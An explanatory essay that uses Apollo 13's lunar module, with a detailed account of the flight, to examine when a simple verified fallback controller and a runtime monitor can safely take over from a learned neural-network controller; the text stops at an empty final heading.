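# The Apollo 13 lunar module as a lifeboat, and whether a simple fallback can safely take over from a learned controller

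## What is a fallback controller, and why compare it with the Apollo 13 lunar module?

In April 1970 an oxygen tank failed on Apollo 13, which was meant to be NASA's third Moon landing. According to NASA's *Post Launch Mission Operation Report No. 1* (1970), the main spacecraft lost its ability to generate electricity, provide oxygen and produce water. The lunar module, a smaller craft with its own air, batteries, engines and guidance, kept the three astronauts alive for nearly all of the trip home. It could do far less than the main spacecraft and could not have landed on Earth, but it could run without the failed tanks.

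Engineers who let neural networks steer aircraft, cars or robots often add a second, much simpler controller that takes over when the network is about to put the machine in danger. This fallback controller is meant to keep the machine and anyone in or near it safe, and it usually won't finish the machine's original task. The lunar module played a similar role on Apollo 13. Less than two hours after the first report of trouble, Mission Control told the crew "we're starting to think about the LM lifeboat" (LM stands for lunar module), and the crew replied that they were thinking about it too. American Spacecraft's *Apollo 13* reproduces the exchange.

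### What a controller does, and what makes one learned

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands, such as those sent to an engine or brakes, often many times a second. A thermostat does this with one reading and one switch, while an autopilot uses many of each. A person can also be a controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), treats a human pilot as one kind of main controller that a backup may have to overrule.

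In an ordinary controller, an engineer writes the rule that turns readings into commands, and other engineers can read and question it. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded data or by trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers a training program adjusts a little at a time until the outputs score well. Engineers use learned controllers because nobody knows how to write a complete rule for a task like steering through a busy street by camera, and a network can learn a decent one from examples. But the formula may hold millions of numbers, few of which mean much on their own, so an inspector can't find a line in it to check against the requirement "do not hit the cyclist".

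### Why testing does not settle the matter

A learned controller should be tested, and rejected if it fails, but testing alone would take too long to show that it meets the safety standard of commercial aviation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers there have to show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so a thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log that many. Even if there were no failures in that time, the test would only show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the true failure rate was below about three in a billion hours. If someone retrained the network along the way, the count would arguably have to start again.

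The same arithmetic applies to hand-written controllers, but if a controller's rule is simple enough, engineers can prove that it never commands anything dangerous instead of waiting a century. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues nonetheless judge that the complexity of learned systems, and the way they change, often rules out rigorous guarantees. Five years later, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still describe severe problems in scaling formal proof up to large networks and in stating precisely what to prove.

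The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble the world, and they may not. Driving well through ten million sunny scenes is little evidence that a network can drive in snow at dusk. Zheng and colleagues argue that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine will stay within its limits, or fail safely, once conditions differ from those in training. They also consider it insufficient to measure how varied the test inputs were or how much of the network they activated. Their reason is that information can be lost at every step from sensors through perception and planning to physical action. For example, a car can still hit a pedestrian whom its vision model has labeled correctly.

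### The fallback, the monitor and the recoverable state

If nobody can show that a learned controller is safe, engineers can leave it alone and add a fallback controller that they can try to show is safe. The fallback is separate, simpler and not learned. Its only job is to keep the system safe, which usually means abandoning the task, and that job is small enough to check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that proving the safety mechanism correct gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the proof when the main controller changes. This is a large part of the attraction for a company that wants to update its network every month.

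A monitor chooses between the two controllers by deciding at each moment whether the learned controller may keep control. The Simplex architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback and a monitor that switches between them. Run-time assurance is the broader practice of checking commands while the system operates and replacing or altering them where necessary. The early uses of Simplex were in flight controls and industrial machines. More recently, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) applies it to the control of communication networks, and *GURU* (2026) applies it to learned software agents that do engineering work. In *GURU*, a conventional solver or other validated algorithm is the trusted fallback, and a rules engine is the monitor.

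The monitor has to act before something goes wrong, while the fallback can still prevent it. Suppose a neural network drives a car, and the fallback can only brake as hard as possible. Hobbs and colleagues imagine such a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. It still satisfies the rule "don't touch the wall", but no brakes could stop it in time. If the car were half a mile back at the same speed, the brakes would have plenty of room to stop it.

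The half-mile car is in a recoverable state, meaning the fallback controller can still keep the system safe from there. The monitor has to hand over control before the car leaves the last such state, which may be well before a passenger notices anything wrong. Whether a state is recoverable also depends on what the fallback can do. Ice on the road or worn brake pads can make a recoverable state unrecoverable even if the car hasn't moved. So a designer who overestimates the brakes will set the monitor to act too late.

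Fallbacks differ in how long they keep control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which step in for an emergency and hand control back as soon as they can, from reversionary controllers, which take over and complete the rest of the trip in a simpler way. The lunar module was the reversionary kind, because there was no working service module to hand control back to.

A fallback and a monitor add cost and parts that can break, and they give an attacker more to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against the arrangement where a simple controller could do the whole job, and they doubt its value where nothing critical is at stake. They also say that it should add to a designer's confidence in the main controller, not substitute for that confidence. The arrangement therefore suits cases where failure would be serious, only a complex or neural controller can do the work, and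 neither testing nor analysis can certify that controller.

### The three Apollo craft

Apollo 13 flew toward the Moon as three joined craft. NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970) describes what each was for.

The service module held the main engine, with 20,500 pounds of thrust, and most of the oxygen, water and propellant. It also held the three fuel cells, which made electricity from oxygen and hydrogen and sat in the same bay as both of its large oxygen tanks. Nobody could live in the service module, and it could not return to Earth, so the crew would normally cast it off just before entering the atmosphere.

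The command module was the cabin, with couches and controls for three. It was the only one of the three craft with a heat shield that could bring people down through the atmosphere, and it could float. It had small thrusters for turning but no main engine, and it depended on the service module for nearly everything it consumed. Its own three entry batteries were for the last stretch of the flight.

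The lunar module was built to carry two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface and back. Its designers planned for it to operate for 48 hours after separating from the command and service module. Each of its two stages had an engine. The larger engine produced a little under 10,000 pounds of thrust, about half as much as the service module's engine. The module had a main guidance system and a simpler backup for aborting a landing. Its six batteries held about 65 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as a mid-sized electric car's battery today, and it had no fuel cells to generate more electricity. It also had no heat shield, so it would have burned up re-entering Earth's atmosphere.

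The lunar module could serve as a lifeboat for most of the journey, but the crew still needed the command module, with its heat shield and entry batteries, for the final descent.

### What the comparison can support

The claim is that a simple fallback can safely take over from a learned controller that nobody has proved safe, and that Apollo 13 gives some reason to believe this. However, Apollo 13 had no learned controller. People wrote the programs in its computers, and the failure was in its hardware. The Apollo 13 Review Board traced the accident to an electrically started fire in oxygen tank no. 2.

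When an oxygen tank ruptures, it stops supplying oxygen and the gauge readings drop. A learned controller that has gone wrong may keep issuing commands at full strength, and each command may look normal. The damaged service module issued no commands to steer the spacecraft somewhere the crew did not want to go. Apollo 13 is therefore at best evidence about what a backup needs once somebody has decided to use it, not about whether a monitor will catch a bad neural network.

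The difference between hardware and software failures is a little smaller here than it sounds, though. Apollo Explorer's copy of *Moonport*, a NASA history, quotes the Board's conclusion that the accident was not a chance malfunction in the statistical sense, but resulted from an unusual combination of mistakes and "a somewhat deficient and unforgiving design". Design flaws that cause no trouble until particular circumstances arise are also familiar in software, learned or otherwise.

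The takeover is the part of the 1970 Apollo 13 mission that can apply to learned controllers. Any safe takeover has to meet four conditions, and missing one can be enough to lose the vehicle. These conditions are the standard for judging both the Apollo record and the engineering evidence on learned controllers.

1. Somebody or something notices the trouble in time. "In time" means while the system is still in a recoverable state, which an alarm that sounds at the moment of damage does not guarantee. Apollo 13 had three trained people on board and a room full of specialists on the ground, and they had hours to work with. A car's monitor may have a fraction of a second and no one to consult.

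2. The backup does not share the failure. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables both the main system and its backup. A second copy of the same neural network gives no protection against a mistake the network has learned, because the copy will make it too. *GURU* cites operating experience with digital equipment in nuclear plants, where the main worry of this kind is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the backup to a different design. The lunar module had different engines and its own tanks and batteries, but it flew attached to the craft that had failed.

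3. Control passes without a dangerous gap. At no point may both controllers be steering, or neither. The backup also has to be awake and properly informed when its turn comes. NASA's *Apollo 13 Mission Report* (1970) notes that the crew powered up the lunar module and aligned its guidance platform with the command module's before shutting the main craft down. Had the main craft gone dead first, they would have had a working lifeboat with no ready reference for which way it was pointing.

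4. The backup can reach safety from where it starts. A car can usually stop, and a stopped car is mostly a safe one. A spacecraft 200,000 miles from Earth has no equivalent of stopping, so its backup must last all the way to somewhere safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar line for cars. Most existing checks, it observes, deal with immediate dangers such as a collision or leaving the road, and it adds a test of whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's remaining budget to complete the mission. For the Apollo 13 crew the budget was the hard part. The lander's designers had planned for two people and 48 hours, and the accident left three people about 87 hours from splashdown.

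## How did the lunar module bring Apollo 13 home?

NASA counted mission time in hours, minutes and seconds from launch. The oxygen tank burst at 55:54:53, and the crew splashed down at 142:54:41. James Lovell commanded the flight, Fred Haise was the lunar module pilot, and the command module pilot was John Swigert, who had joined the crew only days before launch.

### Two hours of leaking oxygen

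NASA's Review Board traced the burst to a ground procedure two weeks before launch. Workers heated the tank for about eight hours to empty it, which probably welded its safety switches shut and ruined the insulation on the wires inside. When the crew switched on the tank's fans in flight, a damaged wire short-circuited, and the insulation burned in the oxygen until the tank failed.

The escaping gas blew a panel off the side of the service module and left the other oxygen tank leaking. The shock also closed the oxygen valves to two of the three fuel cells, and both cells stopped about three minutes later. The third cell ran on the leaking tank until the pressure fell too low to feed it, which took about 130 minutes. For a while that cell couldn't maintain the voltage alone, so the crew connected one of the command module's entry batteries. The command module would need that charge in the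 last hour of the flight, so it would have to be replaced before then.

Once controllers had ruled out faulty instruments, they tried to save the leaking tank. They had the crew turn on the tank's heaters and fans to raise the pressure, then close the valves to the two dead fuel cells in case the oxygen was escaping through them. Neither step worked. Meanwhile, the venting gas kept turning the spacecraft, and the service module's thrusters burned about 70 pounds of propellant in 39 minutes to counter it.

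### Switching on the lunar module

By about 57:40 the crew had entered the lunar module and begun to switch it on, with less than half an hour of oxygen left for the last fuel cell. None of the activation checklists on board fitted the situation as written. The normal checklist assumed that the craft was already in orbit round the Moon and the crew were in spacesuits, and the activation section of the contingency checklist took two hours. According to NASA's mission report, the crew worked through selected segments, skipped a radio they didn't need, and set up hoses to move air that would otherwise have gone through their suits. Controllers followed their progress and told them what to do next. By 58:40, about an hour after they entered, the lunar module was running and the command module was off.

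The hardest thing to transfer to the lunar module was the record of which way the spacecraft was pointing, which the crew needed before they could usefully fire an engine. In each craft, gyroscopes held a platform at a fixed angle to the stars inside three pivoting rings called gimbals, and a computer calculated the craft's orientation from the angles of the rings. Without power, the platform lost its alignment. A crew would normally restore it by sighting stars, but the burst had surrounded Apollo 13 with sunlit debris, and the astronauts couldn't recognize the constellations.

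The crew copied the alignment from the command module to the lunar module by hand. In *Apollo 13 Guidance, Navigation, and Control Challenges*, Goodman (2009) explains that they left the command module's guidance system on as long as possible while they shut down everything else. Swigert read out the angles of the guidance system's rings. Lovell converted them with pencil and paper into angles for the lunar module and asked Mission Control to check his arithmetic.

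For about 2.5 minutes during this handover, neither craft was actively controlling which way the spacecraft pointed. This risked gimbal lock, which happens when a spacecraft turns so far that two of the rings line up and the platform loses its alignment. The crew had just worked hard to save that alignment. They restored control as soon as anyone noticed, and the platform did not lock.

NASA's Review Board judged that the gap in steering had not been hazardous, because even after a gimbal lock there would have been time to establish a new reference. That seems right for this spacecraft, because it was coasting on a path that did not depend on which way it pointed, and the next burn was about three hours away. But a safe takeover is supposed to leave no such gap. Apollo 13 avoided harm only because it had nothing to hit, whereas a car at 60 miles an hour would travel two and a half miles without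 steering in the same time.

The lunar module's radio also caused trouble, because it used the same frequency as a transmitter on the rocket's spent third stage, which was on its way to crash into the Moon. The stage was supposed to hit the surface before anyone turned on the lunar module's transmitter. Now both were on at once, and Goodman reports that this complicated tracking for about six hours. Controllers' first fix produced data that their computers couldn't use. They then had the crew turn off the lunar module's transmitter for five minutes so that it would return to its normal frequency, and moved the rocket stage's frequency further away.

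### The way back

When the tank burst, Apollo 13 was no longer on a free-return trajectory, a path round the Moon that brings a spacecraft back to Earth without another large engine burn. The crew had left that path a day earlier with a small burn, to save propellant for the landing and widen the choice of landing sites. Without another burn, they would have swung round the Moon and passed about 2,500 nautical miles from Earth, too far out for the atmosphere to slow them.

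The fastest way home was to turn round before reaching the Moon. A burn of 6,079 feet per second would have brought the crew down about 118 hours into the flight, a day sooner than they landed, and the figures for it were already on board. But the burn needed the service module's main engine, and the combined craft was too heavy for it unless the crew first jettisoned the lunar module, which was keeping them alive.

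Controllers did not trust the service module's engine. It needed a lot of electricity, which the service module could no longer generate, and nobody knew whether the burst had damaged the engine or the structure that would have to withstand its thrust. They kept the engine as a last resort and left the service module attached until a few hours before entry, partly because the entry batteries could still have fired the engine and partly because the service module protected the command module's heat shield from the cold.

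That left the lunar module's descent engine, whose normal job was to lower the craft to the lunar surface. The Apollo 9 crew had tested it in Earth orbit a year earlier with the two craft docked, so pushing the command and service modules with it was not a new idea. The four burns, with figures from Goodman's table of events, were these:

| Start of burn | Change in speed | Engine | Guidance | Purpose |
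|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61:29:43 | 37.8 ft/s (26 mph) | Descent engine | Main system, on automatic | Regain a free return |
| 79:27:39 | 860.5 ft/s (587 mph) | Descent engine | Main system, on automatic; abort system as a check | Get home sooner, and to the Pacific |
| 105:18:28 | 7.8 ft/s (5 mph) | Descent engine | By hand, using the abort system's display | Steepen the entry |
| 137:39:51 | 3.0 ft/s (2 mph) | Small thrusters | By hand, using the abort system's display; main system as a check | Steepen the entry slightly more |

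The lunar module had a main guidance system and a simpler backup, the abort guidance system. Neither could plan a trip to Earth. The programs for that were in the command module's computer, which was off, so Mission Control calculated every burn and radioed the figures to the crew, who wrote them down. Goodman concludes that the crew could not have returned on their own.

The first burn came five and a half hours after the burst. Controllers wanted it early because the copied alignment was still good and might drift if they waited. A smaller burn of 17 feet per second would have returned the capsule to Earth, but on land in Madagascar. They chose a larger burn that aimed for the Indian Ocean south of Mauritius, at about 152 hours into the mission, so that the crew would come down in water even if no later burn was possible.

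Even pointing the spacecraft was awkward. The lunar module now had a fully loaded service module on its far end, and its usual attitude stick did not give enough control in two of the three directions. The crew had to turn the craft with the hand controller meant for moving it sideways and up or down. After the burn they tried to set the craft rolling slowly so the Sun would warm it evenly, which was difficult with the attitude displays switched off to save power. Nobody had trained for it. The crew eventually taped notes to the displays to remind themselves which push of the controller produced which turn.

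The second and largest burn began two hours after the closest approach to the Moon and cut the trip by about nine hours. It also moved the splashdown from the Indian Ocean, which had few recovery ships, to the Pacific, where the main recovery ship was waiting.

Controllers could have brought the crew home much sooner, 118 hours into the mission, by having them cast off the service module and then make a burn of about 4,700 feet per second. But that burn would have used nearly all the descent engine's propellant, and casting off the service module would have left the heat shield exposed to the cold for days. The plan was also much less forgiving, since a one-degree pointing error would have needed a later correction of about 87 feet per second, against 22 for the slower option. Controllers chose the slower option, which by their estimate still left about 13 hours of supplies. They gave up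 a landing one day earlier for more room for error, and I think most designers of a fallback would make the same choice.

Before that burn, the crew checked the copied alignment against the Sun, which was easy to find among the debris. The alignment was off by no more than about half a degree, within the one-degree limit controllers had set. Controllers gave the crew six rules for shutting the engine down early, because the spacecraft was already on a path to Earth and a burn that started to go wrong was worse than no burn. The engine ran for 264 seconds, and the crew didn't need the rules.

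Afterwards, the lunar module's own measurements indicated a good path into the atmosphere, but tracking from the ground showed that the capsule would pass too high for the atmosphere to capture it. It had to enter at between 5.25 and 7.4 degrees below the horizontal, ideally at 6.5. The path also kept getting shallower over the following days. Nobody established exactly why, though a slow gas leak and the lunar module's cooling system were both suspected causes.

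By the third burn, at 105:18, the main guidance system was off to save power, and the crew aimed the spacecraft by looking out of the window. Lovell lined up the two points of the crescent Earth with a mark in a sight, and the crew checked the alignment against the Sun through a telescope. The abort guidance system then held this direction as a reference. During the burn, Lovell controlled roll, Haise controlled pitch, the abort system controlled yaw, and Swigert called out when to start and stop. They deliberately shut the engine down a second early, because correcting too long a burn would have meant firing thrusters toward the command module.

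Controllers had planned to use the main guidance system for the last burn. But according to NASA's mission report, the crew had powered it up in an unusual order, which made the computer skip a step that should have zeroed its error display. The needles showed large errors even when the spacecraft was pointing the right way. The system was also using more propellant than expected, so Mission Control switched to the abort system, the simplest guidance system on the spacecraft, and the three astronauts again flew the burn by hand.

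### Making the supplies last

The lunar module had to support the three astronauts for 83 hours, nearly twice as long as on a normal flight. Water seemed likely to run out first. The astronauts drank little of it because most of it went to cooling the module's electronics, so turning equipment off saved both water and battery charge.

Until the second burn, the lunar module drew about 30 amperes. The crew then cut this to 12, or about 360 watts, roughly what a desktop computer uses when running a demanding game. They left on only the radio, a little telemetry, the warning system, the coolant pumps and the fans that moved the air. Water use during the flight ranged from 6.3 pounds an hour down to 2.6.

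This left the crew cold and short of sleep. The lunar module's cabin settled between 54 and 60 degrees Fahrenheit, and the command module fell to about 43. The astronauts first slept in the command module, but it soon became too cold, so all three crowded into the lunar module and took short naps. For roughly the last 16 hours, they couldn't sleep there either. Water droplets covered the command module's windows and then its walls.

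The crew had enough oxygen, but removing carbon dioxide from the cabin air was a problem. Canisters of lithium hydroxide absorb the gas, and the crew needed about 85 hours' worth. NASA's Review Board lists 53 hours' worth in the lunar module and 182 in the command module, but the command module's canisters were square and the lunar module took round ones.

Engineers in Houston designed an adapter that the crew could build from things they had on board, and tested it on the ground before the crew built theirs. The astronauts sealed a plastic bag, meant for storing a liquid-cooled undergarment, over one side of a square canister. They ran a hose from the lunar module's suit system into a corner of the bag and taped it in place, so that the suit fans pulled cabin air through the canister. They built two of these adapters, and after about 20 hours taped a second canister onto each.

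According to NASA's mission report, the crew had meanwhile run the lunar module's first canister for twice its rated life. The indicated carbon dioxide pressure reached 14.9 millimetres of mercury, just under the relaxed limit of 15. With the adapters working alone, it stayed between 0.1 and 1.8.

The lunar module also recharged the command module's three entry batteries, which had been partly drained. They held a total of 99 ampere-hours when the crew shut the command module down. From about 112 hours into the flight, the lunar module charged them through the cable that joined the two craft, using a new procedure. One battery took 15 hours to charge and another took about three. This raised the total to 118 ampere-hours, of which 29 remained at splashdown. Without the recharge, the same entry would have left about 10.

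The Review Board estimated that the lunar module had 4.5 hours of power, 5.5 hours of water and 124 hours of oxygen left when the crew jettisoned it. The mission report gives 18 hours for water because it counted all of the roughly 50 pounds remaining and assumed that most of the equipment would stay off, while the Board counted only 28 pounds as usable. The Board's figure is the better guide to how close this was, because a crew preparing for entry needs the equipment on. If the crew had skipped the second burn and come down nine hours later, they would have had to save several more hours' worth of power and water.

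### Back into the command module

For the descent, the crew had to return control to the command module, which had been off for more than three days. No crew had ever shut down a command module in space and restarted it. A team of controllers had left the normal shift rotation and spent two days writing and testing the restart procedure.

At 133:24 the astronauts powered up the lunar module three hours early, mainly because they were cold and the supplies now allowed it. After the last burn they cast off the service module at 138:01:48. Its thrusters no longer worked, so it couldn't back away as it would on a normal flight. Instead, the crew used the lunar module to push all three craft forward, Swigert released the service module, and the lunar module then pulled the capsule back. When the crew turned to photograph the service module, they saw that an entire side panel was missing.

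The crew began starting up the command module at 140:10, two and a half hours before entry. Normally they would have brought its batteries on line only half an hour before entry. They then transferred the alignment from the lunar module back to the command module, again by reading out angles. The transferred alignment was accurate enough to point the command module's optics toward the stars Vega and Altair, which Swigert used to refine it.

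The crew then rolled the lunar module, still joined to the command module, to 235 degrees for separation instead of the intended 135, which put the command module's platform close to gimbal lock. This second handover had a deadline, unlike the first, and the astronauts were closing the hatches by the time Mission Control noticed the error. Goodman reports that controllers checked the expected distance between the two craft, judged it adequate, and left the error alone because there was so little time.

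The crew released the lunar module at 141:30:00. They had left some air in the tunnel between the two craft, and its pressure pushed the craft apart without using propellant the command module needed for entry. The command module reached the top of the atmosphere at 142:40:46 and steered down with its own guidance system, which had spent about 80 hours without heat. It landed about one nautical mile from its target, and the astronauts were on the recovery ship within 45 minutes. The remains of the lunar module fell into the Pacific northeast of New Zealand.

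## How separate, simple and well prepared was the lunar module?

Apollo 13's lunar module only partly matched the popular account of a small, independent ship standing by in case the main one failed, which is roughly what an engineer wants from a fallback controller. Flight controllers made up for much of what the module lacked.

### Starting a lifeboat from a dead ship

The lunar module's descent stage, the lower half with the legs and the larger engine, held four batteries of 400 ampere-hours each. The ascent stage, the upper half with the cabin, held two of 296 ampere-hours each. All six batteries were available, but the crew couldn't simply switch them on.

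On the way to the Moon, the lunar module drew a little power through a cable from main bus B, one of the command module's two main power circuits. *Day 3, part 3*, an annotated transcript of the flight (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2019), explains that this supply ran the lunar module's heaters and powered the relays for selecting its own batteries. Main bus B lost power about three minutes after the burst, when its fuel cell stopped. The relays opened, and the four charged descent batteries could then be connected only through switches that needed electricity to close.

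The controller responsible for the lunar module's power first asked colleagues to revive main bus B briefly. The team then settled on a way to start the lunar module without that bus. The crew disconnected the command module's supply and reset the switch that selected between that supply and the lunar module's own. In the lunar module, Haise joined the two main circuits and turned on one of the ascent-stage batteries. Current from that battery flowed through the joined circuits to the controls for the descent batteries. Haise could then connect all four descent batteries and turn off the ascent battery.

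About five minutes after Mission Control began dictating the steps, Haise reported that the lunar module had power. By the controllers' latest estimate, the command module's last fuel cell had roughly ten minutes left.

The dead bus probably wouldn't have killed the crew by itself. It had lost its power supply, but nobody had shown that it was broken, and the crew later used an entry battery to check it. Briefly drawing power from that battery might have closed the relays at the start, though this would have used some of the charge needed for landing. Still, the accident that made the lunar module necessary had also disabled the normal way of turning it on. An inspector who checked only that the lunar module's batteries were full would have missed this.

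The dependence on the command module for the descent to Earth was much more serious, because no switching could remove it. If the burst had cracked the command module's heat shield, which faced the service module, even a perfect lifeboat would only have delayed the astronauts' deaths.

### The simpler system inside the lunar module

The lunar module was a full spacecraft, and its normal start-up took several hours and 59 pages of instructions. Its main guidance computer was the same model as the command module's, with different programs, and its gyroscope platform was the same type. A design flaw in that computer could therefore have affected both ships, and moving to the lunar module would have been poor protection against it. This didn't matter on Apollo 13, where the trouble began in an oxygen tank.

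Goodman describes how the lunar module's main and abort guidance systems differed:

| | Main guidance system | Abort guidance system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Same model as the command module's | A different computer, with hardware and software from other contractors |
| Motion sensors | On a platform inside pivoting rings | Fixed to the craft, smaller and lighter |
| Landing on the Moon | Yes | No |
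| Getting back to orbit and meeting the command module | Yes | Yes |
| Planning a return to Earth | No | No |
| Work on Apollo 13 | Controlled the first two burns | Gave steering cues for the last two burns and held the craft steady |

The abort guidance system was the closest thing on the spacecraft to a fallback controller. On a normal landing mission it ran alongside the main system, and the lunar module pilot kept it ready to take over at any time. Its job was only to get the crew away from a failed landing and back to the command module.

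Even this system was only partly separate. Its sensors needed regular realignment from the main system to stay accurate. Both systems also sent their commands through the same control electronics, so a fault there could have disabled both.

On the third burn, when the main system was off, the crew's sightings of the Earth and Sun replaced that realignment. The abort system could also guide a burn by itself, but controllers didn't use that mode because they doubted the system's accelerometers after so long in the cold and trusted the burn time that the ground had calculated.

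Controllers switched to the abort system for the last burn because the main system's needles looked wrong and a simpler system was already running, which is much the same reason that engineers add a fallback. But the crew had just copied the main system's alignment into the abort system. That alignment was sound. If it had been wrong, the abort system would have had the same error, and the crew would have had to catch it by looking out of the window.

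The abort system also held the spacecraft steady while the crew closed the hatches for the last time. It then kept the empty lunar module within five degrees of its set direction until radio contact ended, more than an hour after the command module left.

The command module had a still simpler backup, a flight control system with no software. The crew couldn't use it for most of the trip home because they had shut down the whole command module.

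### What NASA had planned, and what it improvised

NASA's engineers had considered using the lunar module as a lifeboat long before Apollo 13. In a chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Lovell traces the idea to 1962, shortly before NASA chose a mission with a separate lander. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston dropped the idea in a 1964 study, on the grounds that "no single reasonable CSM [command and service module] failure" would stop a crew from using the service module's engine.

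That reasoning failed on Apollo 13, where the engine may have been undamaged but controllers wouldn't risk using it. The study had also treated the lifeboat mainly as a spare engine, but the crew needed air and power as well.

By Apollo 10, the first flight to take a lander to the Moon, people were again discussing using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Oxford University Press (2020) quotes Cynthia Wells, an engineer who had worked on one of the studies, as saying, "Everybody laughed at it." The same account describes the module's emergency role as one of thousands of "carefully scripted" horror stories.

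That goes too far. Haise had spent fourteen months at the factory that built the lunar module and had a reputation as the astronaut who knew it best. Yet he had trained to use it only as a backup engine and, by Lovell's account, had never heard of using it the way the crew did. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, probably has the balance right. It reports that engineers had studied lifeboat plans for several years, and that people retrieved many of those studies during the flight, but that none of the plans had anticipated a situation this bad.

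Accounts differ on whether anyone had rehearsed using the lunar module as a lifeboat. EBSCO's *Apollo 13 Crew Survives Onboard Explosion* says controllers worked out the procedure during a training simulation not long before the flight. But Interbartolo's *Apollo 13 Case Study*, a NASA training briefing, says the idea of a full lifeboat had been suggested but "never worked in a simulation". That could mean that an attempt had failed or that nobody had tried. Both accounts could be true if controllers drafted procedures after a simulation went badly and never ran them again, though neither says so.

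The transcript somewhat supports the view that the controllers already had some procedure prepared. When the flight director asked how to get the lunar module's radio working, the power controller replied that they had a procedure for turning on the power. Mission Control began dictating it to the crew a few minutes later. Writing it from nothing in that time would have been fast, but the controllers knew the wiring well and could perhaps have done it.

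Training clearly helped. NASA's mission operations report says the simulation staff played a very important part in preparing the crew and ground team for abnormal operations. Interbartolo says earlier work on running both craft at minimum power also contributed greatly.

The engine was the best-prepared part of the lifeboat. NASA knew from the Apollo 9 test that it could push both craft, and the autopilot had a setting for the two joined together. The method of aiming by the Earth and Sun came from emergency planning for Apollo 8. The crew still had to make changes in flight. After the first burn, the autopilot was using about 1% of the thruster propellant every hour to hold the spacecraft steady. Controllers ran simulations and then had it tolerate errors of up to five degrees instead of 1.4. They also had the crew disable the downward-firing thrusters, because metal deflectors below them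 were cancelling out most of their push.

Earlier preparation helped the crew live aboard the lunar module for several days. The module carried an emergency checklist for cutting power, which, with minor revisions, reduced consumption to about a fifth of normal. NASA's Review Board judged that existing plans and checklists were adequate to extend life support well beyond its intended duration.

Most of the improvisation was at the joins between the two craft, such as the canister adapter, the battery charging and the restart of the command module. After casting off the service module, the crew also had to steer a lunar module attached to a bare command module, a combination nobody had ever flown or practised flying. Designers could easily miss problems like these even if they designed each craft carefully.

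Goodman concludes that the crew could not have returned without Mission Control, but NASA had prepared for a long loss of radio contact. The command module's computer could navigate and plan a trip home by itself, and earlier in the flight the crew had taken sightings to calibrate its sextant for that purpose. Those programs became unavailable when the command module lost power, so the failure that forced the crew to rely on the lunar module also removed their backup for losing the radio.

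As a precaution, controllers had read out figures to the crew for a burn home at 59 hours, before the lunar module had made any burns. The figures might have helped if the radio had failed soon afterwards, but they would not have replaced the ground tracking that later revealed the error in the entry path.

Apollo 13 is weak evidence for a backup that has to work quickly and without help. Goodman points out that there is no time to write new procedures during launch or re-entry, so crews need responses prepared in advance. Most fallbacks for learned controllers in cars and aircraft are closer to launch or re-entry than to a three-day coast home.

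### How much depended on timing

The lunar module's specialists happened to be on duty when the tank burst, because Lovell and Haise were scheduled to enter the craft. The Review Board found that at another time on the way to the Moon, assembling a full team would have taken at least half an hour. This luck was useful but probably not decisive, because controllers didn't need the lunar module team until more than an hour after the burst.

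The timing of the burst mattered far more, and a broken gauge may have made it happen earlier. At 46:40 the quantity sensor in oxygen tank no. 2 failed, a fault Interbartolo describes as unrelated to the damage that caused the accident. Mission Control therefore asked the crew to run the tank's fans more often than the usual once a day. Interbartolo argues that on the normal schedule, the fan run that started the fire would probably have come while the lunar module was on the Moon.

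The landing was planned for about 104 hours into the flight, and the stay was to last 33.5 hours. A burst during that time would have left one astronaut in orbit in a failing ship and two on the surface. The ascent stage could have brought them up, but it would have left behind the descent engine and four of the six batteries. The two remaining batteries were meant to last a few hours. *13 Things that Saved Apollo 13* cites the NASA engineer Jerry Woodfill, who has studied the mission in detail and thinks the lunar module could not have served as a lifeboat after the landing.

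Woodfill also argues that a much earlier burst would have been fatal, because the supplies would have run out on the way home. That is plausible given how little power and water remained, though it partly depends on whether controllers could have found a quicker route.

Even on a flight with a lunar module, the crew would have had a fully stocked lifeboat for less than half of the planned 241 hours. They would have discarded the ascent stage before starting home, leaving about 73 hours with no lifeboat. In the terms used for fallback controllers, the loss of both oxygen tanks was recoverable at 56 hours into the flight but probably would not have been at 110.

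Apollo 8, which also carried Lovell, orbited the Moon without a lunar module sixteen months before Apollo 13. After the same accident, its crew would have had only the command module's entry batteries, which EBSCO estimates would last about ten hours, and a trip home from near the Moon took days.

### Trouble in the lifeboat

The lunar module developed an electrical fault of its own. At 97:13:53 the current from each of its four descent batteries jumped from no more than 3 amperes to over 30, and the reading for battery 2 exceeded its 60-ampere scale. Haise heard a thump from below and saw small particles streaming out near batteries 1 and 2 for a few minutes.

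The surge lasted about two seconds. Afterwards, batteries 1 and 2 supplied 9 of the 11 amperes in use, but within ten minutes all four batteries were sharing the load equally again. The Review Board found that the event looked like a short circuit that had cleared itself, and called it potentially serious. It was unrelated to the oxygen tank.

Controllers had plans for cutting power further if a battery failed, so losing one need not have been fatal. But the lunar module had only about 190 ampere-hours left at the end, less than half the capacity of one full descent battery. The crew had no second lifeboat, and a lasting fault could have used up much of that margin.

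Less than twelve hours later, a safety disk burst as expected and released 27.5 pounds of helium from the descent engine's pressure system. Engineers had designed the vent so that its thrust would cancel out, and had told the crew that it wouldn't push the spacecraft. But the escaping helium reversed the slow roll that was keeping the temperature even, and sped it up from one turn every 18 minutes to one every two minutes. The only harm was that the crew had to switch antennas more often, but the change was another surprise from a system that everyone was relying on.

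### Counting the backup twice

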